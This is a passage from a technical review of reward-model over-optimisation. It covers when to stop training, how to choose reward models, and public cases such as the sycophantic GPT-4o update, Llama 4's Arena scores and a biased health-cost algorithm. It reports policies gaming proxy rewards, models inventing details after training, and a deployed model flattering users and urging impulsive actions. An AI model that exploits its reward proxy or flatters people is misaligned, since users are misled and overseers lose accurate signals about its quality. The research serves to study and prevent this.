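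For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M, and 57.1% for M. When noise changed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted this proxy slightly better than √(ln M). For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(ln M) had a small but statistically significant advantage. The experiment is strong evidence that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, and weaker evidence for the exact formula. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit by only about 40%.

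The law implies a stopping rule in which the budget K grows like ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one lets the model exploit the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons would justify adding at most about 2.3 to the budget. For best-of-N, where K is close to ln N − 1, N should grow no faster than M.

The developer can't get the first budget from the rule, because they don't know p. That budget can't simply be ln M. The largest N in the experiment corresponds to a K of about 8, so if ln M were the right budget, the peak would have stopped rising after a few thousand comparisons. It kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, where ln M is 12.6. A developer would have to find the peak once with true scores and then use the rule to adjust the budget as the data grow.

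Aouad and colleagues chose N by gold scores, so their experiment shows how high the peak is but doesn't test whether the rule finds it. They studied only best-of-N and a reweighting of already sampled answers, and did not train a language model against the proxies. In their theory, the proxy makes the best possible use of the comparisons, so an excessive budget is wasteful but harmless, whereas with a real proxy it can make the answers worse.

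### Falls and plateaus in later experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories. During training, judge models compared pairs of each model's new stories, and a larger gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, rated the results. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter model learned from a judge of the same size that reasons before giving its verdict. The model's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points around step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while its rating by the training judge kept rising. On the usual Elo scale, a story from the last checkpoint would beat one from the best checkpoint only about 15% of the time.

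A stopping point from one run may be badly wrong for another. With the same judge, an 8-billion-parameter model peaked around step 130, while two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model peaked at step 420.

Over-optimisation also occurs when the reward comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

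These declines can also occur when answers are checked without a gold model, so they are not just disagreements between two models. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), which uses problems with checkable answers, accuracy sometimes fell as real reward models chose among more answers, up to 10,000.

In other runs, the gold score barely declines. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps with a KL penalty, and used the average score from two large reward models as the gold score. After its peak, the gold score fell by no more than 0.10 standard deviations, while the proxy score kept rising. By the end, 41% to 66% of the proxy score's gain had no matching gain in the gold score. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty, an explanation that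 fits the early-stopping account. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. With a suitable penalty, a developer who picks the last checkpoint may lose little, even though the proxy greatly overstates the improvement.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of the constraint that keeps a model near its starting point. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones, and the models' win rates stood in for gold scores.

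Win rates generally rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose constraints, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data, so stopping after a single pass, the usual precaution, would have been too late. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

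Among models of the same size, training loss and ranking accuracy had no discernible relation to win rate, so neither helped much in choosing a checkpoint.

They trace the problem to how little the preference data determine about the model's behavior. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the starting model finds A and B equally likely. The data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss depends only on how the odds between A and B have changed, so it is lowest when A and B remain equally likely. A model that gives A and B 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and C 98%. Even if C is a terrible answer, the shift toward it wouldn't show up in the loss or in held-out pairs that compare only A and B.

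### Stopping by a weaker model's labels

A developer may someday have to train a model on tasks that people can't judge well. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) simulates this by fine-tuning a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The strong model often becomes more accurate than its supervisor, because it starts with a lot of knowledge about the task. With more training, it may also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. When the strong model was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often started falling well before the end of one pass through the data.

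The study measures success by the share of the performance gap recovered. This is 0% if the strong model matches its supervisor, and 100% if it does as well as it would after training on true labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and the strong model's accuracy after training on true labels is 80%, a 10-point difference in the share recovered equals 2 points of accuracy.

On a set of language tasks, stopping at the best step according to true labels recovered 15 points more of the gap than training to the end. Stopping at the best step according to the weak labels recovered about 5 points more, a third of the possible improvement. The weak labels used for validation contain the same kinds of mistakes that the strong model is learning to copy. For reward models trained on ChatGPT preference data, stopping by true labels recovered about 5 points more than training to the end. The researchers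 chose the best step using the test labels themselves, which slightly exaggerates the gains from stopping by true labels.

The stopping point can matter less if the loss includes a term that rewards the strong model for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. In experiments with large gaps between the models, adding this term shrank the advantage of using true labels instead of weak ones for early stopping from 15 points to about 5. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) shows theoretically that early stopping can let the strong model surpass its supervisor when data are abundant, but that it isn't strictly necessary with finite data.

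### Automatic stopping rules

If some measure of true success is available, a program can use it to decide when to stop training. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) proposes ending a run after a downstream test score falls twice in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. In simulations, this rule caught 99% of the over-optimised runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% and wrongly stopped about 25%.

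This is an easy test because true quality in a healthy simulated run rises steadily to the end. Real runs can level off, as those by Wang and colleagues did. If quality is flat and the scores differ only by independent noise, any three successive scores are in falling order one time in six. Over ten evaluations, the rule would stop the run about 77% of the time. Stopping on a true plateau does little harm, but the same noise could end a run that is still improving slowly.

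*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose a checkpoint without a validation set. The method uses each answer's reward and the probability the model gave to each token, which the training program already records during reinforcement learning. For each checkpoint, it takes the questions from the preceding 100 steps and ranks them by the model's uncertainty, measured as the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens in its answers. It then averages the rewards on only the most uncertain few percent of questions and selects the checkpoint with the highest average. The idea is that easy questions no longer distinguish the checkpoints.

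They trained three models of about a billion parameters or fewer on three sets of mathematics problems, with three random seeds each, and tested the chosen checkpoints on four benchmarks. Their method was best or tied for best among five selection methods in 20 of the 36 combinations of model, problem set and benchmark. They set the percentage of questions using one of the benchmarks, MATH-500, so the method depended on some held-out answers. On the other three benchmarks, its checkpoints had a higher average accuracy than those chosen by validation reward in 21 of 27 combinations. Many differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

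In this study, the reward came from checking mathematical answers, so it was close to the true objective. The method reduces the noise and computation involved in choosing a checkpoint, but it cannot correct a biased reward. If a reward model overrates confident nonsense on hard questions, averaging its scores over the hardest questions could make the choice worse.

### How well a gold model represents people

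A gold model can agree with people about as often as another person does and still lead developers to stop training at the wrong time. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared human judges with simulated ones for training models to follow instructions. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, and a fourth person agreed with them 66% of the time. When people supplied both the training comparisons and the final evaluation, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With a single GPT-4 judge in both roles, win rates did not fall, so a developer relying on that experiment would have trained for too long.

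GPT-4 judged much more consistently than people do. When the researchers replaced it with 13 varied simulated judges and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, the rise and fall returned. They suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to exploit. Gao and colleagues used perfectly consistent gold labels, so with the same number of human comparisons, the peak would probably come earlier than their curves show.

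The simulated judges were much better at comparing whole training methods. Their ranking of the methods and existing models in the study had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. These candidates differed a lot in quality, which makes them easier to rank than neighbouring checkpoints.

Gao and colleagues also point out that human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want, and that a gold model trained on those labels inherits the error. An experiment that treats the gold model's scores as the truth can't detect it. They expected that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which their GPT-3 models were not.

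A gold model may also become less reliable as training changes the answers. The judge in the story-writing study agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people had written all those stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated checkpoint began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect repetition that a person would notice after reading twenty.

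Wang and colleagues found that a model's behaviour can change greatly while its gold score stays level. They asked their models about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. The starting models invented details in 83% and 95% of cases, which rose to 97% and 100% after training against one proxy. Training against another proxy raised the share of ordinary factual questions the models left unanswered from 10% and 21% to 67% and 98%. The prompts used to measure the gold score rarely included questions without an answer, so a developer watching that score would have had little warning of the fabrication.

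## Choosing a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons

The results of training against a reward model also depend on which reward model the developer picks. Developers can train several on different data or download public ones. The true objective is the quality of the policy, the language model that training produces. Measuring it takes a full training run and a round of human judgements for every candidate, so developers usually rank reward models by accuracy on held-out comparisons. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) described this use of accuracy as common practice, but noted that whether accuracy predicts the policy's quality was still an open question.

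Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which both write out reasons before giving a verdict. Their accuracies on three public benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. When each was used as the reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. But on independent tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

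Lai and colleagues attribute this to reward models reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason, such as preferring a comforting answer because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to add bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that missed the real difference between the answers, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The explanation is plausible, but this comparison involves only two reward models, and another language model both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

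### What stored comparisons leave out

The answers in a public benchmark come mostly from models other than the policy being trained. During training, a reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts, and these may differ from one another in subtler ways than the benchmark answers do. A reward model that can tell a strong chatbot's answer from a weak one's may be much worse at ranking two answers from the same chatbot.

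The policy's answers also change as it trains. Suppose that a reward model ranks every pair correctly unless exactly one of the answers contains an invented citation, in which case it wrongly scores that answer higher. If 2% of the policy's answers contain one at the start, about 4% of random pairs have exactly one such answer, so accuracy is about 96%. Training rewards the invented citations, so they become more common. Once half of the answers contain one, accuracy is 50%, although the reward model has not changed.

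Accuracy also depends only on which answer scores higher. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 1, but the size of the lead matters a great deal in reinforcement learning.

### Why training with an accurate reward model can be slow

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this effect through reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's answers to one prompt. If y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the policy, and r is the score, then

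reward variance = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))².

In the simplest kind of policy, each possible answer has its own adjustable parameter, and a higher parameter makes the answer more likely. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning changes each parameter at the rate

probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score).

In an invented example, a policy gives a good answer 10% of the time and a poor one 90% of the time. Reward model P scores them 1 and 0. Reward model Q scores them 0.51 and 0.50, because it uses the rest of its range for gibberish that this policy never writes. Both models rank the pair correctly. During training, the log-odds of a good answer rise at a rate of 2 × p × (1 − p) × g, where p is the current probability of the good answer and g is the gap between the two scores. The gap is 1 for P and 0.01 for Q, so training with Q takes 100 times as long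 as training with P.

With a KL penalty, longer training may not repair the damage. If the penalty has strength λ, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of a good answer by e^(g/λ). When λ is 0.05, training with Q raises the share of good answers from 10% to only about 12%, however long it runs, while training with P raises it to almost 100%.

Razin and colleagues prove a more general result for language models. The time needed to raise the average true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. They also show that, for the simple kind of policy, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. Training with the inaccurate model is fast if it scores one excellent answer far above all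 the others and the policy already gives that answer often enough.

The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a reward model separates only answers that a policy almost never gives, that policy will learn very little from it, but another policy may learn quickly from the same model. So no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

None of this applies to best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

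### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They varied the share of training prompts whose answer pairs came from the policy itself; the other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers. They treated a gold reward model's scores as the true reward and used them to label all the pairs. They made a sixth reward model by moving the gold model's scores closer together without changing their order.

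| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True judge, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

They put all the scores on a common scale, since multiplying a model's scores by ten would otherwise multiply their variance by 100. They then trained the policy with each reward model. Across the six reward models, the rise in true reward after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on stored answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

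The sixth reward model, which was designed to have perfect accuracy and very little variance, contributes a lot to the negative correlations. Accuracy on the policy's own answers ranks the five trained reward models in the same order as reward variance does, so this experiment can't show which of the two matters more for ordinary reward models. Accuracy on stored answers ranks them in nearly the reverse order. A developer who relied on it would have picked the reward model with the lowest variance and the lowest accuracy on the answers it would score. Razin and colleagues report that reward models of this kind worked poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

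High variance is most valuable in short training runs, and accuracy becomes more important as training continues. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true judge, whose variance was only 0.26. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

Variance alone isn't enough to choose a reward model either. In a test with four public reward models and several policies, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the true reward.

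In other cases, the more accurate reward model also produces the better policy. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared two judges that score science answers against written criteria. One was a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the other was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. The classifier matched the reference labels better, scoring 0.835 against 0.609 on a standard accuracy measure. Training with the classifier raised the policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643, while training with the larger judge raised it to 0.594. Accuracy may not fully explain this difference, because the classifier gave a graded score on each criterion while the larger judge gave only yes or no, and graded scores can separate answers that meet the same criteria.

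### Some ranking errors do no harm

Accuracy also counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors hardly affect training and others speed it up. If a reward model overrates a bad answer but still scores it below the policy's average, training generally doesn't make that answer more common.

Underrating a mediocre answer can even help training. Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44, so by the formula above the mediocre answer's parameter initially rises about 26 times as fast as the excellent one's. The policy may settle on the mediocre answer and take a very long time to leave it. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids this problem.

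Shang and colleagues used this analysis to improve the accuracy measure. Their version doesn't count a ranking error if every worse answer in the comparison scores below the policy's average. They trained four small policies with each of 13 public reward models and treated another reward model's scores as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the rise in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that rise stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The comparisons used stored answers, so the results don't show how well accuracy on the policy's own answers would have predicted the rise.

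### Where benchmark scores have predicted results

RewardBench 2 is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts that test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other skills. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. One of the six parts has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on this part if it scores all the right answers above the wrong ones and leaves a larger gap between the two groups than among the right answers.

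Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well the benchmark in *RewardBench 2* predicts best-of-n results. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from the same language model on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and average task score was 0.87. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank.

The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same initial policy separately with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. A low benchmark score was a rough sign of a poor result, but well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to about 60. The scores after training come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show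 how much the policies declined with further training.

Some of the top-scoring reward models barely helped the policy. They had started from a different version of the language model than the policy had. Results also dropped significantly when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to "take the recipe" of a top reward model, applying its data and training method to their own starting model and prompts, instead of downloading its checkpoint. The benchmark still helps identify good recipes, but developers have to check the new reward model they train.

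In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested their benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, against human votes on policies trained with different reward models. They measured accuracy on 16,038 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users, then used nine reward models to train separate copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and collected 12,190 votes on the results. Accuracy was the best predictor of the votes, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots had almost no relation to the votes, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

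With nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, assuming normally distributed data. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of metrics and prompt types, so the best correlation they found is probably somewhat too high. The nine policies were also close in quality. On the usual Elo scale, the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time.

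Accuracy may have done better here than in the experiments by Razin and colleagues because Frick and colleagues trained with DPO. For each prompt, the reward model ranked 16 answers from the starting model, and the policy then learned to prefer the top answer to another of the 16. Only the order of the scores mattered, as in best-of-n, so low variance could do no harm. The answers also came from the starting model throughout, which limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may have different requirements.

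Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, also found benchmarks informative, but for the earlier step of choosing which language model to turn into a reward model. They turned 40 language models into reward models and tested whether the original models' scores on general benchmarks predicted the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench. Many correlations were 0.8 or higher, but single benchmarks were much worse at identifying the top few models, and combining several benchmarks improved this. Ahrabian and colleagues trained no policies, so the study can help a developer build an accurate reward model but can't show whether it will produce a good policy.

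### Six reward models and one exception

People also disagree about what makes a good answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 pairs has two answers of similar general quality, only one of which meets that user's criteria. Ma, Gao and colleagues used six reward models both for best-of-16 sampling and for training a small policy with PPO. The rank correlation between accuracy on the benchmark and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two older benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

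These figures can't support Ma and colleagues' description of their benchmark as a faithful predictor of results. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The narrow confidence intervals they report are for each model's accuracy, measured on hundreds of pairs, not for the correlation.

Most of the disagreement comes from one reward model, InternLM2 1.8B. It had the lowest accuracy of the six, about 54%, but came second in both uses. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.70 and 0.90. Choosing by accuracy would still have selected the best reward model for both uses, InternLM2 7B.

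A wrong choice could have made the policy worse, though. PPO with InternLM2 20B, which was about 66% accurate, lowered the policy's score from 0.14 to 0.08, while PPO with the far less accurate 1.8B model raised it to 0.33. Ma and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which may have worsened over-optimisation.

### Which comparisons to hold out

A validation set for choosing a reward model should consist mainly of answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, generated by the policy that the developer is about to train. The best evidence for this comes from the five reward models in the table above and from the mismatched models in the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues. Researchers have not yet tested this approach on a large pool of public reward models. Comparisons between other models' answers are still useful for ruling out very weak reward models.

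A held-out set with several answers to each prompt is better than one with only two. The developer can then put all the reward models on a common scale and measure their reward variance on the same answers used to measure accuracy. Accuracy matters more for best-of-n or DPO. For reinforcement learning, the developer should also be wary of a reward model that gives a policy's good and bad answers almost the same score.

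Random pairs rarely include the answers that a reward model overrates most. To find them, the developer can sample many answers to each prompt, take the one that each reward model scores highest, and check these answers by hand or against an answer key. Frick and colleagues did this with up to 32 answers to questions that a program could check. On programming questions, many reward models chose worse answers as the number of options grew. For reinforcement learning, the test set should also include answers from a short training run with each of the leading candidates, because training may teach the policy tricks that it rarely used at the start. In the example with invented citations, such a run would reveal the problem that was not visible in the 96% accuracy.

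Evaluations should report accuracy separately for each kind of prompt, since a policy can exploit a weakness in any one of them. In the data from Frick and colleagues, a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted human votes slightly better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) also recommends checking calibration, which is whether the sizes of the rewards are meaningful, because rankings alone can hide calibration problems.

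These checks can reduce a long list of reward models to two or three. Even the improved accuracy measure from Shang and colleagues predicted results poorly, so a developer with enough resources should then train a policy briefly with each remaining model and compare the policies on a gold holdout.

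## Cases from systems in public use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers could score every candidate on the true objective or a close substitute. Developers of public systems rarely can, and they seldom publish the scores of the candidates they rejected. Their mistakes become known mainly when users complain or outsiders get unusual access to the data. These cases show that choosing by a proxy goes wrong in real products, and some also show the consequences. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because companies have little reason to write about an update whose proxy scores turned out to be right.

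### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to replace the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with an updated one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the evidence before launch was mixed. Offline evaluations, which use stored test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the company also gave the update to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the update.

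Some expert testers who talked to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company considered holding the update back based on the testers' doubts alone, but launched it because of the positive signals from users.

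The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, all of which the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, discourages. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Neither account includes the A/B results or a rate of sycophantic answers, so although the withdrawal shows that OpenAI came to prefer the old version, the size of the regret is unknown.

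The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward signal in training, so user ratings helped both to train the candidate and to judge it. If people tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the change then appears as an improvement in the test. A longer test might have caught the fault, since according to the first account it came from focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

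This explanation is OpenAI's early assessment. The new reward signal was one of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over problems of behaviour or personality even when A/B tests look good, relying on qualitative evidence if necessary. The expert testers had acted as a very small gold holdout, because they judged the model by the Model Spec rather than its popularity. Giving them more weight would have prevented this mistake, but blocking updates on a vague sense that something is off will sometimes stop a good one too. In its accounts, OpenAI does not say how often such doubts had been right before.

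### A word limit in Claude Code

A smaller case from 2026 involved a model's instructions instead of its training. Anthropic wanted its programming assistant, Claude Code, to write less, so it tested an instruction limiting final responses to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25 words. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic added the instruction on April 16. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop in quality for two models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

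Here a wider set of offline tests was enough to reverse the decision. The first tests may have left out the kinds of work that the word limit harmed, or included too few cases to detect a 3% drop.

Anthropic ran the broader tests because it was already investigating complaints about Claude Code, which also had two unrelated faults that spring. It began investigating in early March, but at first the complaints were hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Complaints after release come from the system's actual users, but they can be a slow and noisy way to learn that a choice was wrong.

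### A health score that predicted cost

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients with the greatest needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had its inputs, predictions and training objective, and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

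The software predicts a patient's total medical costs for a year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as an input. The industry also used cost to evaluate such software. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

As a predictor of cost, the score looked accurate and even fair. Among patients with the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

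By contrast, Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the software automatically identifies patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of recorded conditions is itself a proxy, because it depends on who gets a diagnosis. But Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function at the same score.

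Both results can hold because less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, such as transport and work, and to lower trust in the health system. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

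To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors could have corrected the error, because the software also refers patients who score above the 55th percentile to them to decide whether to enroll. But 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, hardly more than the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

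The researchers then trained three new models on two thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the rest. The table shows the share of each total that each model's top 3% of patients accounted for. A random 3% of patients would account for about 3%.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
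|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. If the goal is to reach the patients with the most chronic conditions, choosing the best predictor of total costs has a regret of 14.8 − 10.5 = 4.3 points, so the programme misses 29% of the conditions it could have covered. The choice changes who gets help even more, with the share of Black patients nearly doubling from the first row to the last.

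Each model performs best on the label it learned to predict, so held-out data can't show which of the three is best until someone decides what the programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall, which is a good argument against using total cost as the label. They also assume, as the hospitals do, that the sickest patients benefit most, but they don't test this.

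The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the inputs or the training method. When the paper appeared, the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a better version for a future release.

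### Choosing among private models by public vote

Human votes from Chatbot Arena served as the reference in Han and Kim's study of cheap judges. A company that uses the same votes to pick which model to release is treating them as a proxy for how useful the model will be to its customers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased models on the site under anonymous names, while the public saw a score only for the one they released. The researchers counted 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

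Meta's tests came just before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version ranked second but fell to fifth when the leaderboard adjusted for length and formatting, as The Decoder reported. The standard version that Meta had released ranked 32nd. The leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

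The 32nd place shows that the advertised score belonged to a different model from the one people could download. It is not evidence that the votes picked a bad model, because it comes from the same kind of votes as the second place. In January 2026 The Decoder reported an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks. A list of scores assembled this way can show a combination of results that no single model achieved.

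Nobody has measured how useful the private models would have been to customers. Singh and colleagues offer indirect evidence from three fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, which drew 0%, 30% and 70% of their training data from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the win rate against a small Llama model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

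*The Leaderboard Illusion* interprets this as overfitting to the leaderboard. But the model may have become better at conversation, which MMLU does not measure, without learning more facts. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a language model, not people, judged the ArenaHard answers.

The sharpest disagreement is about how much luck raises the best of many private scores. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points from testing twenty in another. LMArena replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the scores vary, and estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

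The formula for the winner's curse supports the smaller figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high on average, or 2.25 standard errors. With 1,000 votes each, the highest-rated of 27 would be rated about 22 points too high.

A gain of 22 points raises the expected win rate against a previously equal opponent only from 50% to 53%, but it can move a model several places up a leaderboard when scores are close. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The uncertainty on each score was about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not surprising.

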